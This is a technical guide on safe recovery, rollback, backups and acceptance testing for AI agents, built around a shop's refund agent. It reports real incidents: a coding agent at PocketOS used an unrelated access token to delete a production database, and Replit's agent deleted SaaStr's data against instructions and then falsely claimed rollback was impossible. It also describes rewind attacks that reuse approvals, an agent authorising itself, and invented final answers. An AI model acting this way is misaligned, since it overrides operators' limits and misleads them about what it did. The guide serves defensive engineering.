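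Sometimes the shop can't check whether a refund went through. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ADF-EA* that it then can't guarantee all three things it wants, which are to report truthfully, never pay twice, and eventually pay everyone it owes. Suppose the customer has the money in one case and the request got lost in another, but the two cases look identical to the shop. To pay the customer in the second case, the shop must at some point send the request again, but it would do the same in the first case and pay twice. Deciding at random doesn't help. Only more information or a guarantee from the provider can, so before connecting an agent, the shop should choose a provider that supports idempotency keys or at least lets it look up past refunds.

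ADF-EA itself controls physical devices, for which a second attempt may have physical consequences. It separates situations that a simple retry loop would treat alike:

| What the evidence shows | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The action failed | Retry, if the device's rules allow it |
| Nothing certain | Look again or stop |
| The action worked and its effect still holds | Move on |
| The action worked, but its effect has since disappeared | Restore the effect, if a later step needs it |

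A robot putting an object in a cabinet may find that the door has swung shut. Reopening it counts as a repair, not a retry. If the robot has let go of the object but no sensor can confirm where it landed, another attempt might push a second object in, so the robot has to look first. In simulated tests, ADF-EA finished all 14 scenarios designed to be completable and sent no forbidden commands. But much of the evidence came from the simulator, and real sensors are less reliable.

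Even if the payment provider reports no record of the refund, the request may still be waiting in a queue. Before retrying without a key, the shop needs to know that the first request can no longer take effect.

### Putting the final step last

Suppose a customer wants to return a €150 coat. The agent has to change the order's status to "return accepted", book a courier to collect the coat, and pay the refund.

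| Step | How to undo it | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|
| Change the status | Restore the old status, if nobody has changed it since | Nothing |
| Book the courier | Cancel the booking | €5 |
| Pay the refund | Send the customer an invoice, which they may ignore | Up to €150 |

The invoice is a form of compensation, but the shop can't count on getting the money, so it should plan as if the payment were final.

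Assume that each step fails 2% of the time, independently, and that the shop abandons the task when one does. If the agent follows the order in the table, a failure to book the courier costs nothing, because the agent only has to restore the status. A failed payment costs the €5 cancellation fee. It happens when the first two steps succeed and the third fails, so the expected loss per task is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.02 × €5 ≈ €0.10.

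If the agent pays first, a failure in either of the other steps leaves the customer with both the money and the coat. The expected loss is then

(0.98 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.02) × €150 ≈ €5.82.

That is about 60 times as much, with the same steps and the same failure rate. The second figure is a worst case, since some customers would pay the invoice and the shop could often book another courier. But changing the order of the steps would add no expense.

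The gate should still check the payment at the beginning, so that any refusal comes before the agent books a courier. It can reserve the €150 first, since a reservation is easy to release, and pay at the end.

If the provider's reply to the payment request gets lost, the agent must not immediately start undoing earlier steps, because cancelling the courier would be a mistake if the customer has already received the money. The courier stays booked and the €150 stays reserved until the gate has looked up the refund.

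Some tasks have more than one step that can't be undone. The shop also wants to email the customer that the refund is on its way, and it can't take that message back. The email should go after the payment, because it would be false if the payment failed. It is also safe to leave until last, because the shop can keep trying if sending fails, and a customer who receives the email twice loses nothing.

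## Keeping the recovery path itself safe

A recovery path runs after something has gone wrong, so it may have to work with missing records, a malfunctioning agent or a damaged machine. It also needs the authority to overwrite data, repeat payments or set a stopped vehicle moving again, so a badly designed one can do more harm than the original fault.

### A restored agent can pay twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number for the transfer, and the bank pays. To confirm receipt, the agent then contacts a service that Bob controls, which returns a garbled reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it requests the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank's check for duplicates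 finds no match, and Bob receives another $500.

The reference number is the idempotency key, but it fails here because the agent makes it up. An ordinary program that restarts from a saved state usually sends the same request again, but a language model may write a different request. This can happen even at settings meant to make its output repeatable, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the next token.

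In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. This shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but the rate in practice would probably be lower than 100%, because the experiment was small, used a single model, and always restored the agent to just before the payment. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users had reported repeated emails with one framework and repeated charges with another.

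The AgentRewind experiments showed that restoring the agent's memory along with its files makes it more likely to finish its task. The coding service Replit does this too. According to Neon, whose database software Replit uses, a rollback resets the agent to what it knew at the point being restored. The agent then forgets anything it did to the outside world after that point, so something else has to keep a record of those actions.

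For the shop, that means keeping each refund's number in the gate's log, which restoring the agent can't change. If a restored agent requests the same refund again, the gate can return the earlier result.

Approvals need the same treatment. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. In the tests, the attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. The employee needs only access to the rewind function, not hacking skills.

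Two rules follow. Let *E* be the set of outside effects that have happened and *U* the set of approvals that someone has used. If *E*′ and *U*′ are the same records after a restore, then

*E* ⊆ *E*′ and *U* ⊆ *U*′.

A restore may change the agent's files and memory, but it may not remove anything from either record.

The rules also apply when the gate's database needs restoring. Last night's backup contains none of today's payments or approvals. The gate can rebuild the payments from the provider's records, but those records don't show which approvals the shop has used. So the shop should cancel every approval issued before the restore and ask for new ones where necessary.

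Zheng and colleagues propose a tool that records irreversible effects and uses a language model to compare each new request with them. If a new request means the same as an earlier one, the tool would return the earlier result. If the recipient is different, it would block the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They have not built the tool and acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request. The shop doesn't need a model for this, because ordinary code can compare the order, amount and destination of two refunds.

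### Checking a restore before it takes effect

A task with several possible routes needs a more thorough check. The main example in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) is an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at supplier L, and tries to merge that branch into the current task. Software that checked only the restored workspace might request approval again, or pay L as well as R.

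Their checker relies on a record that the agent cannot alter. The record covers the results the task still requires, which requests refer to the same action, what the system has already authorised, and which rules govern requests that overlap with the change. The checker handles a proposed restore, fork (splitting a task into branches) or merge in four steps:

1. It works out every way the changed task could finish within the policy.
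2. It removes any that could leave a required result with no permitted way to finish.
3. If some remain, it permits exactly those. Otherwise it rejects the change, with a proof that no set of rules could make it safe.
4. It checks the record again just before the change takes effect, because the agent may have acted in the meantime.

If the restored agent requests approval for the laptop again, the system reuses the existing approval. The policy never allows payments to both suppliers, so the agent cannot pay L.

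Even removing an option can be unsafe. If a school still wants two suppliers available, its AI purchasing agent is not allowed to drop either one, even if every step it takes afterward would obey the purchasing rules.

Two plans that are each safe alone can also be unsafe when combined. Suppose a company normally approves new software before deploying it, but in an emergency it may deploy first and file a report afterwards. Both plans contain the same deployment step. If the system allows deployment before approval, the normal plan can't finish correctly, because the approval would come too late. If the system blocks deployment until it is approved, the emergency plan becomes impossible. The checker therefore rejects the combination. The company could fix this by adding a first step in which someone declares an emergency, so that the system could apply the right order.

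The proofs, partly checked in Lean, assume that every tool call passes through the trusted software and that the record is intact. Each call must also match a registered step, which is realistic for purchases and refunds but much less so for a coding agent that writes its own commands.

### Backups within the agent's reach

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with a credential, so it searched for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account at Railway, the company's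 hosting provider. The agent used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. The volume's backups appeared to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the broadest access possible. It also says that Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, while its API carried them out immediately. The agent's request therefore bypassed the recovery path that people using the dashboard had.

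*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed that the data was recovered. The recovery took about 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Most of the delay came before the restore began, when Crane went more than 30 hours without a clear answer while his customers' own customers arrived to collect cars that the restored system had no record of.

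Railway now delays deletions through both routes by 48 hours and has added a delay for backups. However, its *Backups* documentation still stated in early December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Delaying volume deletion doesn't prevent every kind of data loss. In May 2026, a Railway customer asked for help after a command run inside the database destroyed its contents (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). According to the reply marked as the solution, the safeguards used for PocketOS covered deleted volumes, but not valid commands within an intact database. An agent with the database password could cause the same loss.

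The shop should therefore give its backup program a separate credential and keep the copies in an account the agent cannot reach. The program should be able to add copies but not delete them before a fixed date. To check this, the shop can list everything each credential on the agent's machine could destroy, including credentials the agent is not supposed to use. No single credential should give access to both the order database and its backup.

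### Why the agent's word is not enough

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a company that runs a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. After deleting it, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback was impossible.

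That was wrong. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post saying "the rollback did work", and Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made up an answer.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The opposite mistake could be worse. If an agent wrongly reports that last night's backup succeeded, the shop may not discover the problem until it needs the backup.

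Replit responded by separating test databases from production databases and giving the agent access to the documentation, among other changes. The separation is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the agent being right. Access to the documentation should improve the agent's advice, but the shop's staff should still check the backup with the storage provider and the payments with the payment provider.

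An agent's explanation of its own mistake deserves similar caution. The PocketOS agent wrote a detailed confession, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model's explanation can be plausible without describing what caused the action. The access logs are better evidence of what happened, and operators can change the token's permissions without knowing why the agent used it.

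### Repairs that leave the error in place

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of them, the system responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the whole error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form.

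Restoring the agent to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so a restore would have repeated it. In four runs, the error that led to the failure first occurred during a recovery step.

These figures are weak evidence of how often recovery works, because the sample contained only failures. They also rely on annotations by an AI model, and no human checked a sample of them. The experiments on repeated payments and the AgentRewind test give stronger evidence that recovery can make a run worse. In the AgentRewind test, restoring the conversation without the files was worse than never rewinding.

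Using a simple text search, Wang and colleagues also found that a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 25 of 58 runs of one system. In each of those runs, the surrounding software then issued a "final answer" that no agent had produced. For the shop, the equivalent would be a message sent after the agent has crashed, telling a customer that the refund is on its way. A recovery routine should report the failure so that nobody acts on an invented result.

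### A robotaxi that moved too soon

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from the investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Time after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software records a side impact |
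| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect, while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph. It was moving to a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop meant to reduce the chance of another crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the type of collision. It misclassified this collision, so it wrongly pulled over instead of staying put. According to Cruise, an error in the car's map also contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane.

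The recovery manoeuvre depended on the same perception that had just failed. A signal from the wheels ended the manoeuvre; without it, the car might have dragged the trapped woman up to 100 feet. The software never recognised that a person was trapped, although a side camera had her legs in view. A simple check based on different sensors was more useful here than the system's detailed but mistaken account of the crash.

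Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait for remote staff and not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone underneath. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. Blocked streets are a legitimate concern, as when Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut. But collisions are rare and usually involve one robotaxi at a time, so a short wait after each one causes far less disruption than hundreds of cars waiting at dark traffic lights.

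### Keeping recovery independent

At PocketOS and Replit, and in the Cruise crash, recovery depended to some extent on the part that had failed. Designers can look for such dependencies by taking one failure at a time and asking what would still work.

| What fails | Recovery that may fail with it | A more independent choice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes live data | A backup the agent's credentials can delete | A copy in a separate account |
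| The agent is wrong about the state of a system | Asking the agent what can be restored | The provider's own records |
| A car misreads a collision | A manoeuvre chosen from that reading | Standing still until a person has looked |
| The gate loses its records | A total rebuilt from the agent's history | A total rebuilt from the payment provider's records |
| The main computer loses power | A fallback controller on the same supply | A separate battery, or brakes that engage without power |

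A shared power supply is easy to overlook because two programs can seem independent while running on one machine. The pendulum's fallback controller, for example, could keep running after a software crash in the neural network, but a power failure would have stopped both because they shared a chip.

### Limits on automatic restarts

Each restart gives a restored agent another chance to repeat an outside action. If it pays *a* and then crashes every time, *n* restarts lead to total payments of

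(*n* + 1) × *a*.

If the agent repeats a €150 refund after each of two restarts, the customer receives €450. With no restart limit, the daily cap would stop the agent only after 13 payments, totalling €1,950. Keeping a record of finished payments should prevent all the duplicates, and a restart limit reduces the loss if that record fails.

A low limit on restarts rarely prevents a recovery that more attempts would have achieved. If a random fault crashes one attempt in ten, the chance that three independent attempts all crash is 0.1³, or 0.1%, so further attempts would help very little. If a damaged order record crashes the agent every time, no number of restarts will help. Cloudflare's oversized file was a fault of this second kind.

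The shop could allow two automatic restarts per complaint and then pass the case to staff. It also needs a limit across all complaints, perhaps ten restarts an hour, because an attacker can submit many complaints. The software must store both counts outside the checkpoint. Otherwise, each restore would return them to their earlier values, and the agent could restart forever.

### Conditions for resuming

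It is best to write the conditions for ending a stop before anyone is under pressure to end it. For the refund gate, they might be:

- The gate has rebuilt the day's total from the provider's records, and it still reserves money for payments whose outcome is unknown.
- The shop has cancelled all approvals from before the failure.
- Someone has found the cause or switched off the part that failed.
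- The gate refuses a test request for €201.
- A named manager has agreed to reopen it.

If one of these checks fails or cannot finish, the gate stays closed. Staff can meanwhile pay urgent refunds by hand, as long as they record the payments where the gate can read them, because they also count towards the day's total.

When many machines run the same software, a fault in one is a reason to examine all of them. Cruise did not pause its driverless fleet until 26 October, more than three weeks after the crash and two days after California suspended its permits. Koopman argues that a company should stop operations after such a serious event. Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles and promised to install a fix before resuming driverless service. Cruise determined that the car would have stayed still with this update.

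### Who may lift a stop

Stopping is usually safer than restarting, so more people should be able to stop a system than restart one. Any shop employee could close the refund gate, but only two named managers could reopen it. The agent should have no authority to reopen it, however convincing its explanation.

Recovery systems also need to control who can restore data. Replit limits database restores to people who can already edit the database. This is a sensible minimum, but it would not stop a dishonest employee from rewinding an agent to reuse an approval. For sensitive actions, one person should request the restore and another should approve what the agent does afterwards.

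The people in charge must also be reachable and well informed. Cruise's remote staff saw and heard the crash within seconds, but 20 minutes later the company's incident team still classified it as minor. The team took two hours to upgrade it to a major incident. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did. The shop should keep a short contact list outside the systems that might fail, with a deputy for each manager and the payment provider's emergency number.

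### Practising the restore

Cruise had written instructions for responding to a crash, but staff did not follow them because they were "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends regular practice. For data, practice means restoring a backup, because a list of successful backups does not show that anyone can use them.

Once a month, the shop could load the previous night's copy into a spare database, with the agent switched off and its credentials disabled. Staff would check the order count and refund totals against independent records, and time the whole process. At PocketOS, this exercise might have revealed that the newest copy outside the volume was three months old and that nobody knew whom to call.

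The restore procedure should also be reversible. Railway loads a backup into a new volume, lets the customer review the change before it takes effect, and keeps the old volume, so the current data is still there if someone chooses the wrong backup. But customers can restore these backups only into the same project and environment, which makes it harder to practise restoring on a separate system. The shop should also keep a copy it can load elsewhere, in case it loses the whole project.

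## Testing the whole and judging a claim of enforced limits

Someone at the shop has to decide whether the refund agent may handle real money. They probably have the builder's proof and have watched a demonstration in which everything worked. They would learn more from five tests. They should run these on a copy of the whole system, connected to the payment provider's test service, which moves no money.

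The first four tests check for payments that should never go out. One such payment is enough to reject the system until someone fixes the cause. The fifth test measures how much useful work the gate blocks, and some blocking may be acceptable.

### Try each forbidden action

The tester should send requests directly to the gate. A well-trained model may never request a forbidden refund, and a test run through the agent would then not show whether the gate blocks one. Requests just inside and just outside each limit reveal the most.

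| Request | Right answer |
|---|---|
| €200.00 to the original card | Permit |
| €200.01 to the original card | Refuse |
| −€500 to the original card | Refuse |
| €100 when the day's total is €1,900 | Permit |
| Two requests for €100 at the same moment, when the total is €1,900 | Permit exactly one |
| €40 to a different card | Refuse |
| €40 on an order the agent has not looked up | Refuse |

The tester should then load a policy that permits everything and repeat the forbidden requests, which should now succeed. If the €200.01 refund still fails, something other than the policy is blocking it, perhaps a mistyped order number, and the earlier refusal was not evidence that the gate works.

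Some violations take several steps. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. In one attack, the agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. No single call breaks a rule. The gate stopped all nine attacks because it combined locations, past events and the text of documents. A simpler gate that judged each call alone missed six attacks and blocked three of nine legitimate runs.

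The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, and they acknowledge that a test suite designed against a specification will make that specification look better than it is. The shop should therefore ask someone other than the builder to think of sequences of actions to test, such as changing the card on an order and then requesting a refund to that card.

### Look for actions that never reach the gate

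When Kekatos and colleagues audited their own system, they found three tools that could put a protected medical record in a forbidden place without passing the location check. An agent blocked from sending a record could copy it there instead. It could also open a connection to the forbidden place before there was a record to protect and then create the record, as a live agent happened to do on its own.

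They now run an automatic test on every tool that can place a record. The test tries to place one somewhere forbidden and fails unless the tool refuses. The shop could do the same for everything of value the agent can give away, including gift cards, store credit, discount codes and replacement goods.

The audit also showed that the agent could authorize itself to release a record. The gate now tracks who issued each approval and ignores any that came from the agent. To test this at the shop, the tester would have the agent try to create a manager's approval.

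An AI agent can help search for such gaps. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. It advises using AI attackers only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems, which is sensible after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Break each part, then restore it

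The failures listed earlier for the gate can serve as a test plan. The tester stops the order database, delays its responses, corrupts a record and lets the policy expire, sending both permitted and forbidden requests during each failure. The tester notes whether any money moved and what the agent did after a refusal.

Timing matters most for payments. The tester should cut the connection in one run before the provider receives the request, and in another after the provider has paid but before its reply arrives. The second run should end with one payment made and the money still reserved. The tester should also press the stop button during a task and count the payments that go out afterwards.

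The fourth test uses a real backup, as in the monthly exercise described earlier, but with the agent running. After the agent has paid a refund, the tester restores both the agent and the gate's database to an earlier state and tells the agent to continue. The provider's records should still show one payment.

A backup can also bring back old rules, such as a limit that the shop has since lowered. A request just above the new limit would reveal the problem.

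### Count the legitimate work refused

The shop can replay a few months of refunds that its staff checked and found correct. If the gate refuses 30 out of 1,000, someone should read all 30, because a single badly written rule may have caused most of the refusals.

Randomly varying the test scenarios helps to find such rules. When Kekatos and colleagues generated variants of their scenarios, the gate refused a legitimate data connection in all 33 cases because two rules looked up the same permission under different names. The handwritten attack on the rule for data connections had not revealed the mistake because it involved no permission. After they corrected it, the gate missed no attacks and made no needless refusals in 400 generated runs in each of two domains.

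The same gate hindered the agent more when a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, controlled it. The gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary task, compared with 2.4 per task that contained an attack. The model could often find another way, and there were only 12 runs of each kind, but a buyer should still ask how many calls a gate refuses on ordinary tasks as well as how many attacks it stops.

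### What zero failures show

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A system that fails 1% of the time has a slightly less than 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore put the failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a large number of trials *n* with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

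| Trials, all without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the builder then fixes the cause, the tester has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases that matter. Sending the same request to a deterministic gate 300 times amounts to one trial. The generated runs of Kekatos and colleagues put the rate of missed attacks below 1.8%, but they all varied the same seven kinds of scenario, so the bound doesn't cover other kinds or a determined attacker.

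It is also easy to mistakenly count conversations instead of forbidden requests. Suppose the tester runs 300 conversations with a strong model and no forbidden refund goes out. If the model requested a forbidden refund in only three of them, the gate has been tested only three times, and its failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

### An experiment that varied only the enforcement

A system can look safe because its model is well behaved, or useless because its task was impossible. To separate these effects from the gate's, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple program that always makes the same decision in the same situation. They ran it through 400 simulated evacuations with and without the gate, so the gate was the only difference.

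The program tried to evacuate a casualty as fast as possible and deliver the medical record to the receiving facility. It had the travel times but not the rules on sharing records. After a refusal, it read the reason and either tried the next facility or sought the missing authority. The scenarios varied at random in four ways, including whether the fastest facility to reach was forbidden and whether the program could reach any permitted facility.

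| Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: runs that broke a rule | 77.0% | 0% |
| Delivery: runs that delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |
| Recovery: runs with a refusal that still ended in a permitted delivery | – | 80.5% |
| Cost: typical extra work | – | 2 tool calls and 1 round of planning |

The zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.0%. The gate refused something in 308 runs, the same number that broke a rule without it, so there is no sign that it interfered with harmless runs.

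Delivery fell by 15 points, but in 79 runs no permitted route existed, so the right result was to refuse and let the mission fail. A fair assessment compares the gate with the best result the rules allow, because a buyer could get 100% delivery only if the system broke those rules.

The numbers don't quite add up, though. If 79 runs had no permitted route, at most 321 could have ended in a permitted delivery, yet 340 did. The program abandoned only 60 runs, and the researchers don't explain the other 19 that had no permitted route. Perhaps the records in those runs contained nothing protected, so any facility could receive them. A buyer who finds such a gap in a vendor's report should ask for the logs of those runs.

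### Joining proofs, tests and assumptions in a safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into claims that are either true or false, evidence for those claims, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. For the shop, the main claim might be that no more than €2,000 in refunds can go out in a day, and this depends on several smaller claims.

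| Claim | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The rule matches what the shop wants | Managers have reviewed odd cases, such as −€500 | They thought of the important ones |
| The gate applies the rule | A machine-checked proof | The proof checker, compiler and hardware work |
| Every payment passes through the gate | A list of all tools and credentials, and a nightly comparison with the provider's records | Nobody adds another route in the meantime |
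| The gate's records are true | Tests with altered orders | Thieves have no other way to change them |
| A failure stops payments | Deliberate breakages | Real failures resemble the tested ones |
| A restore causes no second payment | Restore tests | The provider reports past payments correctly |

The main claim holds only if all six supporting claims do. If those six are independent, a reviewer who is 95% sure of each can be only about 74% sure of them all (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). It therefore makes more sense to strengthen the weakest claim than to add evidence for one that is already secure.

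Different kinds of evidence can also share a mistake. If one person misreads the shop's policy and then writes both the formal rule and the tests, the two will match and both be wrong.

Safety cases are harder to maintain for AI than for a bridge or a train, partly because a supplier may update the model without notice. External enforcement helps, since none of the six claims depends on the model. After an update, the shop can keep its proof, but it should count refused work again because the new model may phrase its requests differently. Evidence from another installation is less useful. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* describes a ledger that transfers no evidence between deployments. This is strict but reasonable, since another shop may have a second route to its money.

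### What current rules and guidance ask for

The EU AI Act puts its strictest technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure. A shop's refund agent probably isn't one. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can, where appropriate, interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires resilience against errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. The Act does not require fail-closed behaviour or proof that a system's limits hold.

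*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points to Article 72 of the Act, which requires providers to keep monitoring a system after it goes on sale. The Act's duties take effect at different times, so a provider has to check which ones already apply to its product.

Government guidance on agents is more specific, but it is advice. In May 2026, security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint recommendations. The Australian edition, ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. It also recommends ways to return to a known-good earlier version, tests of how the system copes with disruption, and regular assessments of whether agents can get around their safeguards. Under the guidance, designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, never the agent.

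These recommendations match the acceptance tests well, but they don't include a pass mark. Stopping to ask a person by default also works only if enough people are available to answer, as the Waymo cars waiting at dark traffic lights showed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), another edition of the same guidance, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An enforced cap of €2,000 a day would help the shop argue that refunds are such a task.

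The October 2026 document from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It advises them to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes, to build ways to block or terminate agents quickly, to practise their response, and to verify containment before restarting. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations in August to keep the ability to shut agents down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

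### Questions for anyone who claims "mathematically enforced" limits

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) promises "commitments AI agents cannot break". In the design, an agent must attach to every tool call a mathematical proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and only then runs the call. In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip and a visa for a family.

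| Question | Answer for the travel contract |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the limit? | Spending commitments of at most €2,000 including fees, the passport sent only to the consulate, and a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every hotel |
| Which actions pass through the check? | All the agent can take, because it runs in a sandbox and can reach the world only through the contract's tools |
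| What does the proof cover? | Any agent and any sequence of requests, including malicious ones |
| What must people still trust? | The proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does |
| What happens if the check fails? | The call does not run, and the agent receives the reason |
| What happens if the task fails? | The Airlock refunds a €300 deposit that was meant to pay the agency |
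| What permitted work does it block? | Any action for which the agent cannot find a proof |

These are good answers, and the code and proofs are public. The fourth deserves the most attention. Both sides can verify which version of the Airlock is running, but that doesn't show that the version is free of bugs. The spending limit also relies on hotels charging no more than the amount booked. If a hotel adds a tax at the desk, the family can pay more than €2,000 while the contract's records stay below that amount.

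An AI model rates the hotel based on photos and reviews, and the contract accepts that rating as true. A bad hotel with convincing fake reviews could get an 8, and the proof would still succeed.

The contract also has a gap that no proof checker would report, so a person has to notice it. The contract lets the agent book hotels before the visa arrives, and in the example the agent commits €900 while the visa is pending. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets its €300 deposit back but may still owe the hotel €900. A clause requiring refundable bookings until the visa arrives would fix this.

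A buyer should also ask how often the agent fails to find a proof for a permitted action, and who outside the project has tried to break the running system, because the theorem covers neither. It is fair to call the spending limit "mathematically enforced", provided that the hotels honour their prices. It would be misleading to say the same of the hotels' quality, because the mathematics applies only to a number that an AI model chose.
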